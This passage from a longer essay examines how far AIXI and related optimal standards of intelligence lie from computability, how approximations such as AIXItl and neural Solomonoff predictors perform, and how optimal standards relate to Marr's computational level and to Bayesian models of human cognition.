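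A casino could build this machine. When the player presses A, it tosses a coin and pays on heads. On tails, it keeps tossing until a head comes up and counts the number $s$ of further tails. It then runs program $n$ for $s$ steps and pays if the program halts within those steps with output 0. Since $s$ is at least $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, this gives exactly the required odds. The procedure for B is the same, but with output 1.

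An optimal player presses A when the program outputs 0 and B when it outputs 1. In all other cases the buttons are equally good. The player therefore has to separate the numbers of programs that output 0 from the numbers of programs that output 1, and may put every other number on either side.

No program can always press the better button. Suppose one could, and use this player to write a second program that takes a number as input and outputs 1 if the player would press A when the machine shows that number, and 0 if it would press B. This second program has its own number, $d$. If the player presses A when the machine shows $d$, then program $d$ outputs 1 on input $d$, so B was the better button. If the player presses B, program $d$ outputs 0, so A was better. In both cases the player presses the worse button, which contradicts the assumption.

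An almost optimal policy is easy to compute, though. The player runs program $n$ for eight steps, presses the better button if the program has halted, and otherwise presses either. A program that halts later adds at most $2^{-10}$ to one button's chances, so this policy is always within 0.001 of the best. Running the program for eighteen steps brings the policy within a millionth. The exact policy is also limit computable, because a procedure can guess A and switch to B if the program ever halts with output 1.

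The exact policy is uncomputable because of a set of cases in which hardly anything is at stake. This is not true of all uncomputable policies, and AIXI is one exception.

### Where AIXI stands

Even AIXI's predictions are uncomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof for Solomonoff's prior $M$. They construct a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which $M$ gives a probability of at most ½, so $M$ gives the first $t$ bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. If $M$ were computable, this sequence would be too, and the probability of its first $t$ bits would have to stay above some fixed positive bound for every $t$. If that bound were $2^{-30}$, the contradiction would appear by the thirty-first bit, where the probability is at most $2^{-31}$.

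A similar argument shows that AIXI itself is incomputable for every choice of universal computer. If AIXI were computable, some computable environment could simulate it, give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI does, and give a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would learn that its own policy earned nothing. But, as in Orseau's example, its estimate of the value of deviating would never fall below the true environment's prior weight, so AIXI would eventually have to deviate from its own policy, which is impossible.

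In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's distance from computability depends on whether it must be exactly optimal and on which of two definitions of value it uses. The table gives their results for an agent with an infinite future and discounted rewards. Each entry gives the level at which a suitable policy exists, followed by the hardest kind of problem they prove the policy can be made to solve.

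| Standard | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for a known computable environment | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable) | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| AIXI, recursive value | $\Delta_3$; at least as hard as the halting problem | $\Delta_2$ (limit computable); at least as hard as the halting problem |
| AIXI, iterative value | $\Delta_4$; at least as hard as any $\Pi_2$ problem | $\Delta_3$; at least as hard as any $\Pi_2$ problem |

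The lower bounds for AIXI hold for specially chosen universal computers. The slot machine fits the first row because its exactly optimal policy is limit computable and its ε-optimal policies are computable.

In the second row, even rough optimality can be as hard as the halting problem. Leike and Hutter show this by giving a lot of weight to an environment that specifies a program and offers two actions. One action gives a reward of ½ forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing percepts. Because a large part of the agent's future reward depends on whether the program halts, an agent that always comes within $\tfrac{1}{9}$ of the best value in effect solves the halting problem. The casino couldn't build this environment, because it would sometimes have to wait forever before making a payment. The environment still belongs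 to AIXI's class, which includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

### Ties and survival

Two obstacles push AIXI up the hierarchy, and one is the possibility of ties. Closer and closer estimates of two values will eventually show which is higher if they differ, but no estimate can show that they are equal. A policy that must choose exactly the best action, with a fixed rule for ties, can therefore lie one level above the values it compares. An agent can avoid this problem by accepting any action whose value is within a margin ε of the best. It gives up very little, because ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate, and the agent's value then approaches the optimum.

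The other obstacle is the definition of value. Some environments in AIXI's class have a chance of never producing another percept. Hutter's original iterative definition takes the expected reward up to step $m$, counting only histories that last that long, and then lets $m$ grow. If the environment ends, this definition ignores rewards the agent collected earlier. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative definition gives the first action a value of 0, so AIXI chooses the second, even though its reward is smaller.

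This definition is also hard to compute with. It credits a reward only if percepts keep coming, so one must know that for every future step there is a time at which the percept arrives. That is a $\Pi_2$ question, like whether a program halts on every input. The recursive value avoids this problem by counting each reward when the agent receives it, as the Bellman equation does. Since rewards are never negative here, running the environments for longer can only add to the total. The value is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approach from below, which makes it limit computable.

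With both repairs, Leike and Hutter have a version of AIXI that is limit computable and within any chosen margin of optimal. Leike states in his thesis that AIXI without the margin is not limit computable. For the iterative value, he proves this for some universal computers. For the recursive value, he proves only that AIXI is as hard as the halting problem, which does not rule out limit computability. He does show that the exact policy for some other environments in the class is $\Pi_2$-hard.

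In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop the objection that the recursive value treats the end of percepts as the agent's death, when it may only reflect hypotheses that have stopped making predictions. On their alternative reading, the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next, and a cautious agent assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings give the same values, because the worst continuation then earns zero reward, the same as death.

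If the lowest possible reward isn't 0, interpreting the end of an interaction as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices of action. In the paper's example, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before it pays. Rewards at step $t$ are weighted by $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end means death, with no reward afterwards, always taking action 2 is worth only ⅔. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation, which still pays 1 at every step. This adds another ⅔, so always taking action 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better choice.

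The ignorance reading has better computability properties for a wide range of utilities, because a program can approach the values from below. The death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. Ease of computation can't settle that question, because an agent that mistook a real chance of death for ignorance would make bad choices even if they were computable.

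### Must an ideal be approachable?

Leike and Hutter posit that any ideal for a perfect agent has to be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless for guiding practical research. Wyeth's definition of an optimal standard does not require this, and Wyeth and Hutter plan to study utility functions higher in the hierarchy.

The reason to require a standard to be limit computable is that more computing power then helps in a definite sense. For every history, a finite amount of computation is enough to bring a program's answer as close as one likes to the right one and keep it there. If a standard is not limit computable, no program can do this for every history, and it becomes unclear what "approximating the ideal" would mean. The requirement led Leike and Hutter to a limit computable variant of BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike later met the requirement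 for agents that have to predict one another, using a device called a reflective oracle.

But limit computability guarantees very little in practice. In the slot machine example, the guess for some number $n$ may stay wrong for $10^{100}$ steps before the program halts and the guess changes. The longest such wait for numbers up to $N$ grows faster than any computable function of $N$, so nobody can work out in advance how long to wait. If an ideal is useless when nobody can tell how close they are to it, many limit computable ideals are useless too.

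The demand also gives odd results when applied to exact policies. It would penalise a standard because ties between actions are hard to detect, although an agent loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good actions. It makes more sense to apply the demand to values or to ε-optimal policies, and AIXI meets it in both cases if it uses the recursive value.

A standard can be useful even if no program can approach it as a whole. Mathematicians judge a theorem-proving program by whether the statements it proves are true. The set of true statements of arithmetic lies above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so no program converges to it. Still, people can establish many individual truths, and a single false theorem shows that the program is faulty.

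Dropping the condition altogether has a cost, however. Iterative AIXI is a perfectly definite standard in Wyeth's sense. What it recommends can depend on whether an environment would continue forever, which no finite history reveals and no program converges on in general. An engineer who wanted to follow it would often be unable to say whether a change to a program was an improvement. That seems a good reason not to build by this standard, but it doesn't make the standard ill-defined. Leike and Hutter's condition is therefore more convincing as advice about which ideals to work with than as part of what an ideal is. (Some cognitive scientists ask for much more and require that a theory of what the mind computes be tractable.)

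### What approximation has delivered

Hutter's computable version of AIXI is AIXItl, which uses a policy's estimate of its own value only after verifying it with a proof. It considers only policies whose programs are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ computation steps to choose an action. Before each action, it runs all the programs whose estimates have been verified and follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any policy within the same limits whose estimates it can verify.

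AIXItl needs about $t \times 2^l$ steps to choose each action, where $l$ is the maximum program length in bits and $t$ is the number of steps each program is allowed. With programs of only 100 bits, each allowed a single step, a computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. Each extra bit doubles the time. AIXItl also uses far more time than it allows the policies it considers, so it is not bounded-optimal, meaning the best program for a machine with time limit $t$. *From AGI to ASI* concludes that brute-force versions of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for linear gains in intelligence, and are of more theoretical than practical interest.

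In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical program by replacing both halves of AIXI with methods that need less computation. They replaced Solomonoff's prior with a mixture over context trees. A context tree predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. Trees differ in how many recent bits they use, and the number can depend on the values of those bits. There are 458,330 trees that use at most five bits, and more than $10^{22}$ that use at most seven. A method from data compression averages over all of them exactly, giving simpler trees more weight, in time proportional to the maximum number of recent bits used. They replaced the full expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures, mostly those that follow actions that look promising.

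The program started without knowing the rules of any game and learnt to play at or near the optimum in several small domains, including the Tiger task, a simplified form of poker, and tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. This took from tens of thousands to a few million steps of experience. In a version of Pac-Man with a restricted view, it kept improving but stayed well short of the best play. Leike and Hutter called such applications impressive in 2015, but they are now mainly of historical interest. The trees also can't represent a pattern that depends on anything further back than their depth.

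More recent work has concentrated on prediction and replaced the explicit mixture with a neural network. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs, ran them with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict their output. This is meta-learning with random programs as the tasks. With higher limits, a larger network and more data, an ideally trained network would come closer to Solomonoff's predictor.

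Real networks don't reach the minimum loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out how much of Solomonoff's guarantee remains when a predictor's loss is slightly above the minimum. They measure this excess, $\eta$, in bits over a whole sequence, averaged over the training distribution. The extra squared error, averaged over environments using their training weights, is at most proportional to $\eta$. In a single environment with weight $w$, it can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$.

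A predictor can have nearly the same average loss as the exact mixture and still make far larger errors in one environment. Suppose an opening is certain in one environment but has a probability of only one in a million under the mixture. If the predictor is altered to give even odds for each of the 10,000 bits after that opening, each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss. Training sequences almost never begin this way, so the average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In that one environment, however, the agent always encounters the altered predictions. If the bits there follow a definite rule, each prediction adds ½ to the squared error, for a total of 5,000. The exact mixture's total squared error in an environment with a weight of one in a million is at most 14.

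Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models can do very well on average and badly in rare cases. Their theorem also covers cases between the two extremes. If no environment is more than $C$ times as likely in use as it was in training, the error is at most of order $\log C + C\eta$. Trainers can therefore limit the error on a rare but important family of tasks by adding artificial examples of it, which lowers $C$. Finite training data creates a further problem, because a predictor that gives probability zero to something it has never seen has an infinite expected loss.

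Researchers disagree about how much these networks have to do with Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that the network of Grau-Moya and colleagues was trained by ordinary optimisation and that the process generating the programs supplied all the algorithmic structure. That is correct, but the theory of meta-learning predicts it, since the prior enters through the choice of training tasks. The objection is stronger against the broader idea that networks trained on ordinary data generalise well because they resemble Solomonoff's predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is sceptical of that idea, arguing that a preference for simplicity, in networks as much as in Solomonoff's theory, is an assumption that suits some data and not others. Part of the idea could be tested directly, and *Understanding Generalization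 Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes to investigate how far successful architectures already have something like a universal prior before training.

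## How optimal standards relate to Marr's computational level

Wyeth calls optimal standards "essentially equivalent" to Marr's computational level. Whether this is right depends on what Marr meant, which philosophers still dispute. Marr wanted to explain existing systems, above all human vision, and he introduced his three levels using the example of a supermarket cash register.

### The cash register

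Marr starts with what the register does, which is add. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, and it has the same properties whether people write the numbers in Arabic, Roman or binary numerals. He then explains why the register adds prices and doesn't, for example, multiply them. He gives four rules that shoppers expect a bill to follow:

- Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying the something.
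- The order in which the goods reach the cashier doesn't affect the total.
- Arranging the goods in two piles and paying for each separately doesn't affect the total.
- Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall.

Multiplication breaks the first rule because multiplying any price by zero gives zero. Marr writes that the four rules define addition, so the register should add.

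The four rules don't quite determine addition. One can also follow them all by writing the prices in binary and adding each column without carrying. A 3p item and a 5p item then cost 6p together (011 and 101 make 110), and two 3p items cost nothing. One more rule excludes this method: if the price of an item rises by a penny, so does the bill. Starting from the first rule and counting up a penny at a time then always gives the ordinary sum. So a list of reasons determines what a system should compute only if it rules out every alternative. Optimal standards can be incomplete in the same way, since the best policy is undefined until someone has chosen a value function, a prior and a criterion.

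The other two levels concern how the register adds. At the algorithmic level, its designers choose a way of writing numbers and a procedure, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. At the hardware level, they choose the parts. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's circuits, and Marr mentions a tic-tac-toe machine built from a wooden construction set. He considered the levels only loosely connected. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

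Marr thought the computational level mattered most for understanding perception. He compared studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers, without the aerodynamics needed to make sense of a wing's shape. He also wrote that separating the levels lets theorists state that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense or is guaranteed to function correctly".

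### What Marr meant by "why"

Shagrir and Bechtel point out in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that Marr's general remarks about the computational level are brief and somewhat vague, and that philosophers have interpreted them in radically different ways. Some take the level to state the task that a theory has to explain, while others take it to be a rough sketch of a mechanism, with the details to come later.

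The philosopher Frances Egan identifies Marr's computational level with a mathematical function from inputs to outputs. Her main example is Marr's description of the retina as a device that blurs the image slightly and then calculates how the rate of change in brightness itself changes. Suppose the brightness along a line is 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0, and the differences between those are 0, 6, −6, 0. The change of sign from 6 to −6 marks where the brightness jumps. For Egan, the formula for this calculation is the whole computational theory. Interpreting the inputs as light helps connect the theory with vision but isn't part of it.

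Shagrir and Bechtel think Egan is right about what Marr meant by "what" but leaves out Marr's "why". Marr warned that we cannot call these changes of sign "edges" without giving a reason. The reason comes from the world outside the eye, where sharp changes in reflected light often occur at the physical boundaries of objects. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* (2010), Shagrir argues that such an explanation works by showing that relations between the cells match relations between the things they represent.

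Bechtel and Shagrir illustrate this with the neural integrator, a network that helps control eye movements in cats, monkeys and goldfish. It receives signals for the eye's velocity and has to produce a signal for its position. The eye's change of position is the integral of its velocity, meaning its velocity added up over time. For example, an eye that turns at 10 degrees a second for half a second moves 5 degrees. The network performs the same operation on its signals. This match explains why it integrates rather than, for example, factorising numbers, which would not move the eye to the right place.

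On a third interpretation, the "why" is that the system's behaviour is the best available. In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis, in which researchers specify a goal and an environment, work out the best behaviour, and compare it with what people do. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) describes how Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this method to forgetting. The chance that someone will need a piece of information falls in a regular way with the time since they last needed it. A memory that makes information harder to retrieve when it hasn't been needed recently may therefore suit its environment well. Vision scientists use a similar method when they compare people with an "ideal observer", a model that makes the best possible use of the information in a stimulus.

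Marr's phrase about optimality supports this interpretation, but his account of the housefly counts against requiring optimality. He describes the fly's flight control as about five rigid systems. One makes the fly land when its view expands quickly enough, and another makes it chase small moving things. The chasing system is tuned for another fly a few inches away, so the fly sometimes wastes energy chasing a falling leaf or a distant elephant. Marr says that the fly's visual information isn't optimal and that the fly can tolerate the waste. He still thinks scientists can understand these systems as information processors, so he can't have meant that every computational theory describes ideal behaviour.

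### Explaining a system and judging an agent

Suppose a cash register has a fault that adds a penny to every bill over £100. An explanation of the machine has to account for the extra penny, either as part of the function it computes or as an error in computing it. An auditor judging the machine needs only the correct totals, which the fault doesn't change. Marr was mainly trying to explain systems, while someone who applies an optimal standard is judging them, as the auditor does.

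Bechtel and Shagrir find a similar difference between Marr and psychologists who build Bayesian models of the mind. Marr's theories describe, in idealised form, the mathematical function that a system actually computes, whereas the psychologists model the function it should compute and then assume that the real system comes close. An optimal standard resembles one of these Bayesian models, but without the assumption that any real system comes close to it.

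Marr's level also applies more widely than an optimal standard, since it covers any device that processes information, including parts of an agent that have no goals of their own. Marr divided vision into steps, each of which can have its own computational theory. The visual system starts from the image, then describes visible surfaces as the viewer sees them, and finally describes three-dimensional shapes independently of the viewpoint. A policy doesn't specify these steps, so two animals could have the same policy even if only one of them built a three-dimensional model of the scene.

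An optimal standard specifies less than a computational theory. Neither specifies the algorithm or the hardware, but a computational theory of vision does specify the intermediate results. It is easier to go from Marr's computational level to a standard for behaviour than the other way round. For example, we can treat a cash register as an agent that displays a number and gets a reward of 1 if the number is the correct total, so its optimal policy is to add. But knowing the best policy for catching prey isn't enough to work out what an animal's retina computes.

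Wyeth says in a footnote that he believes Marr had in mind solutions that are at least computable. Marr's text supports this, since his description of the top level includes the strategy by which a system can carry out the computation, and the algorithmic level would have nothing exact to describe if no algorithm existed. But Marr didn't think a theorist had to supply the algorithm. He considered Noam Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies how an English sentence breaks down into parts without explaining how anyone finds the breakdown. When critics objected that the theory couldn't run on a computer, Marr replied that formulating the theory and finding algorithms for it were separate tasks, though someone had to do both.

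AIXI illustrates how an optimal standard differs from a computational-level theory in Marr's sense. AIXI is incomputable, so algorithms can only approximate it. It can still serve as a standard, but it would be false as a theory of what a physical computer does.

Wyeth's phrase "essentially equivalent" therefore fits rational analysis best, provided that the subject is a whole agent and nobody claims that the agent behaves optimally. It fits Egan's interpretation poorly, because a bare function from inputs to outputs may describe good or bad behaviour.

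### Core engines and convergent algorithms

Wyeth divides Marr's algorithmic level in two and says little about hardware. An intelligent agent may use an algorithm because it was built that way, or because it discovered the algorithm by thinking and then adopted it, as people did with long division. He calls whatever fundamentally drives an agent's thinking its "core engine", and methods that any sufficiently capable agent would probably discover and use "convergent algorithms". Merge sort, a method for putting lists in order, is also a human discovery, but Wyeth considers it too incidental to belong in a theory of intelligence.

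He tests the division on Bayesian inference, which has a place at every level. He treats Bayes' rule as the optimal standard for filtering problems, and also suspects that it is part of the brain's core engine. His evidence is that people's inferences tend to match calculations that approximate Bayes' rule with a few random samples, and that even infants seem to make some intuitive judgements of probability.

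But he gives another explanation. If Bayes' rule is the best way to make inferences, a brain that learns well might come to use it in many situations without being Bayesian at its core. The core could be a mixture of methods, or there might be no core at all.

Medical diagnosis suggests that if the brain has a built-in version of Bayes' rule, it doesn't handle every problem that the discovered version covers. Suppose a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and one sick person will test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people guess close to 95%, and Wyeth notes that deliberately applying Bayes' rule works better than intuition in such cases.

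The neural networks that came close to Bayes-optimal play after training on many tasks are also hard to classify. Bayes' rule looks like their discovery because nobody wrote it into them, but they came to behave that way through training rather than deliberation. Wyeth's distinction seems clearest for agents that can think about their own methods, though he acknowledges doubts even there. He reads the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as believing that the methods a mind discovers loop back and become what drives it. Wyeth finds this fairly plausible but expects evolution to have favoured a stable core.

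The division matters because two people can disagree about a method while talking about different levels. For example, Wyeth places functional decision theory among the convergent algorithms. Its supporters often defend it with cases such as playing a game against an exact copy of oneself. Wyeth doubts that evolution needed to build it into anyone, but thinks a flexible agent should be able to adopt it when circumstances require.

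### How close people come

Researchers can test whether people match an ideal observer without settling which algorithm people use. In *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, Ernst and Banks (2002) asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch, or by both at once, and made the visual display noisier in some conditions. If the errors of the two senses are independent and have standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_T$, the most precise estimate is a weighted average in which sight has the weight

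$$w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}$$

Suppose typical errors are 3 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. Sight then gets a weight of 0.64 and touch 0.36, and their weighted average has a typical error of 2.4 mm, less than for either sense alone. If noise raises the error for sight to 8 mm, its weight should fall to 0.2.

Ernst and Banks measured each sense separately and used the results to predict how people would combine the two. The predictions closely matched both the weights people used and their gain in precision. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) describe such combinations as nearly optimal when what people saw and what they felt were in the same place. This condition matters for the ideal observer too, because averaging two measurements makes sense only if both are of the same object.

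Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, applied the approach to ordinary judgements. They asked students, for example, how much a film that has made $10 million so far will make in total. Two groups, of 208 and 142 students, each answered questions about five kinds of quantity, and each student saw one of five possible values for each kind.

To find the optimal answers, let $T$ be the total and $t$ the amount so far. If one is equally likely to come across the film at any point up to its total, the probability of seeing $t$ is $1/T$, and Bayes' rule gives

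$$p(T \mid t) \propto \frac{p(T)}{T} \quad \text{for } T \ge t$$

The researchers estimated the prior $p(T)$ from public records, such as those of 5,302 films, and took the median of the posterior as the best guess. That guess depends heavily on the shape of the prior.

| Quantity | Shape of the prior | Best prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life spans, film running times | Bell curve | Near the average at first, then slightly above $t$ | A man of 18 should reach about 75 |
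| Film takings, lengths of poems | Power law (many small, a few huge) | $t$ times a constant | $40 million becomes about $60 million |
| Reigns of pharaohs, terms in the US House of Representatives | Erlang (a hump with a long tail) | $t$ plus a constant | A reign of 11 years becomes about 17.5 |

For the power law, $p(T)$ is proportional to $T^{-\gamma}$, so the chance that the total exceeds $x$ is $(t/x)^{\gamma}$. This chance is one half when $x = 2^{1/\gamma}\, t$, which gives the factor of 1.5 for films if $\gamma$ is about 1.7.

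The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the optimal ones for life spans, running times, takings, poems and terms in the House, and close for the baking times of cakes. The students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. When another 35 students were asked how long a typical reign lasted, their median answer was 30 years, which is too long. With a prior based on that answer, the model predicts a reign of about 23 years for a pharaoh who has already ruled for 11, and its predictions fitted the original answers well. The researchers dropped a question about marriages because 52% of the students answered that marriages last forever.

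These results are impressive because the researchers didn't adjust the priors for the successful cases to fit the answers. But people don't do equally well with everything. *You may know more about Egyptian Pharaohs than about your local bus route*, from the Psychonomic Society, describes later research in which people tended to underestimate quantities related to public transport they knew well, while Australians overestimated the same quantities for buses in Beijing.

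The median of a group's answers can also be accurate when most members know very little. In *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) showed that simple models can reproduce the group's answers even when each person knows only a few examples. Two examples per person were enough to account for the data. They concluded that this was a different theory from the Bayesian one.

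### Deciding from one or two samples

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues accept that individuals don't act as if they had worked out the whole probability distribution. In the everyday predictions, the spread of individual answers roughly matched the posterior distribution, as if each student had drawn one or two totals from it and based their answer on those. The same happened in an experiment where people learnt to sort objects into two categories. The group's average choices fitted an ideal model almost perfectly, but the individual choices of more than a hundred people across seven test objects suggested that each person used only one or a few of the possible rules.

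Vul and colleagues then calculate how much accuracy such a person loses. Suppose one of two actions is right with probability 0.7. Someone who knows this picks that action every time and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single possible state of the world, sampled with the correct probabilities, and acts on it is right with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average accuracy is 50% for guessing, 67% for one sample, 70% for three and 75% for the exact calculation. A single sample therefore provides two-thirds of the exact calculation's improvement over guessing.

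More samples also take time. Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample. If the unit of time is how long one sample takes, a person earns about 0.056 per unit with one sample per choice and only 0.050 with three. Vul and colleagues find that with these rewards, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If wrong choices lose nothing and a sample takes as long as an action, it is better to guess without sampling. If each takes one second, a person who guesses can make 100 choices in 100 seconds and expect 50 to be right, while one who samples before each choice can make only 50 choices.

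This shows that behaviour which looks poor in a single trial can be optimal over a long series if the standard counts the time spent thinking. People may still draw few samples for some other reason. The calculation assumes that time saved on one decision can always be used for another. Someone with an hour to spare and only one important choice to make loses nothing by taking more samples.

### Adjusting the goal until behaviour looks optimal

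Lewis and colleagues observe that when people fall short of a rational analysis, researchers usually either blame limits in the mind's machinery or decide that people had a different goal or had adapted to a different environment. Critics worry that the second response is too easy. Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a version of this complaint in 2011, and Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared Bayesian explanations to just-so stories in 2012. Marcus and Davis (2013) also questioned claims that the mind performs optimally or nearly so.

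In a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The correct choice is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose A alone or A and 4. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994), cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explained the error as a good way of seeking information.

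In their analysis, people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and try to find out whether the rule holds or the two properties are unrelated. Suppose both possibilities are equally likely, and that 10% of things have the first property and 20% have the second. Turning over A would then reduce the uncertainty by 0.61 bits on average, compared with 0.15 for 4, 0.05 for 7 and 0.01 for K, so A and 4 are the two most informative cards.

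The weak point is the assumption that both properties are rare. It suits many everyday rules but not this puzzle, since half of all whole numbers are even. Accepting the analysis therefore means replacing the puzzle's environment with one in which the common answer is better. However, the analysis does make a testable prediction. If the two properties are common, say 70% and 80%, then the 7 card is worth 0.49 bits and the 4 card only 0.03, so people who know the properties are common should switch to the 7, the logically correct card.

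Every policy is optimal for some goal, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The claim that people behave optimally is therefore empty unless researchers have evidence for the goal and the prior that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had such evidence for the prior in most cases, though they inferred the prior for waiting times from the students' answers. They also had to assume a goal. The median is the best guess if the penalty for an error is proportional to its size. If the penalty grew with the square of the error, the best guess would be the mean, and the prediction for the film that has made $40 million would be about $96 million.

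According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Jones and Love argued that Bayesians pay too little attention to the environment, and Chater and colleagues replied that Bayesian analyses often rest on explicit assumptions about it. The reply is fair but limited. Critics can check an explicit assumption, but stating one is easier than measuring the environment it describes.

In 2018, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many findings of suboptimal perception and proposed that researchers stop asking whether people are optimal and instead build a "standard observer", a model meant to predict what people do across many tasks. In *Descending Marr's levels* (2019), Zednik and Jäkel thought this proposal was perhaps too dismissive of optimality at the computational level.

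Findings of suboptimal behaviour do not refute an optimal standard, but people using one must avoid adjusting the goal to fit the behaviour. A critic who infers an agent's goal entirely from its behaviour can never find that it behaved badly, so the goal and the prior must come from another source. In chess, the rules supply the goal, and the tablebase exists before anyone plays the game being judged.

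### Optimality and the algorithm

Even if people's behaviour matched an optimal standard exactly, that wouldn't reveal how they produced it. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio developed two algorithms for stereo vision, the perception of depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Both algorithms were based on the same computational theory, and it took experiments on human perception to convince Marr and Poggio that the brain used something roughly like the second algorithm and not the first.

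Zednik and Jäkel think that a standard observer doesn't solve this problem either. Researchers who rely only on it may neglect many other plausible hypotheses about the algorithm. For example, the medians of the everyday predictions fit a crowd of careful Bayesians, but they also fit crowds in which each person draws one sample or remembers two examples. Only the differences between individuals helped to separate these explanations.

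None of this counts against an optimal standard, which is meant to leave the algorithm open, but it does limit what Wyeth can infer from one. Even if Bayes' rule is the right standard, concluding that the brain has a Bayesian core engine requires evidence about how the brain works internally. Behaviour that matches Bayes' rule is weak evidence, because a brain that had merely learnt to imitate the rule would match it too.

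### Must a theory of the mind be tractable?

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) that a theory of what the mind computes is credible only if a mind with realistic resources could compute it. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some power of its size. Van Rooij prefers a looser condition, which lets the time grow much faster with some feature of the problem, provided that this feature stays small in real life. For example, if the problem's size $n$ is 1,000 and the feature $k$ is 5, a method that takes $2^k \times n$ steps needs 32,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps could never finish in practice.

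Exact Bayesian inference often fails both conditions. Vul and colleagues note that six variables allow more than 3 million possible patterns of cause and effect, and that ten objects can be sorted into groups in more than 100,000 ways. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij argued in 2011 that the usual reply, that the brain approximates, doesn't solve the problem. They said even an adequate approximation takes too long for these problems, so Bayesian modellers can't ignore the algorithmic level.

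Vul and colleagues don't fully meet this objection. They show that a few samples are enough for a good decision, but they assume that people can draw samples from the correct distribution, which may be the hard part. For example, if a sudoku has one solution, the posterior distribution over completed grids given the clues assigns probability 1 to that solution, so drawing even one sample means solving the puzzle. Sampling makes inference easy only for problems where samples are easy to draw, and anyone proposing a theory of the mind that relies on sampling should specify which problems those are.

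Tractability is a reasonable requirement for a theory of what minds compute, because a mind can't compute a function that is beyond its resources. An optimal standard doesn't imply that anyone performs the computation, so it doesn't have to be tractable. The correct solution to a sudoku is still correct if nobody can find it in time. The requirement does apply when someone turns the standard into a claim about a particular mind, as Wyeth does when he suggests that the human brain is natively Bayesian.

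## What an unlimited standard asks of a limited agent

The correct solution to a sudoku is of little use to someone who can't find it in the five minutes they have. An agent is in the same position when it can't meet an optimal standard. Why, then, should theorists describe perfect behaviour before they consider what a real agent could do? And does an agent that falls short of the ideal do anything wrong?

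### Solving a problem with unlimited power first

In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that its exhibitors claimed could play chess. He argued, correctly, that a human player was hiding inside. He also argued, wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess. His reason was that each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, so a device like Charles Babbage's calculating engine can carry it out, but no move in chess follows necessarily from another. He was right about chess moves, but a program can search through the possible moves, and each step of the search does follow necessarily from the one before.

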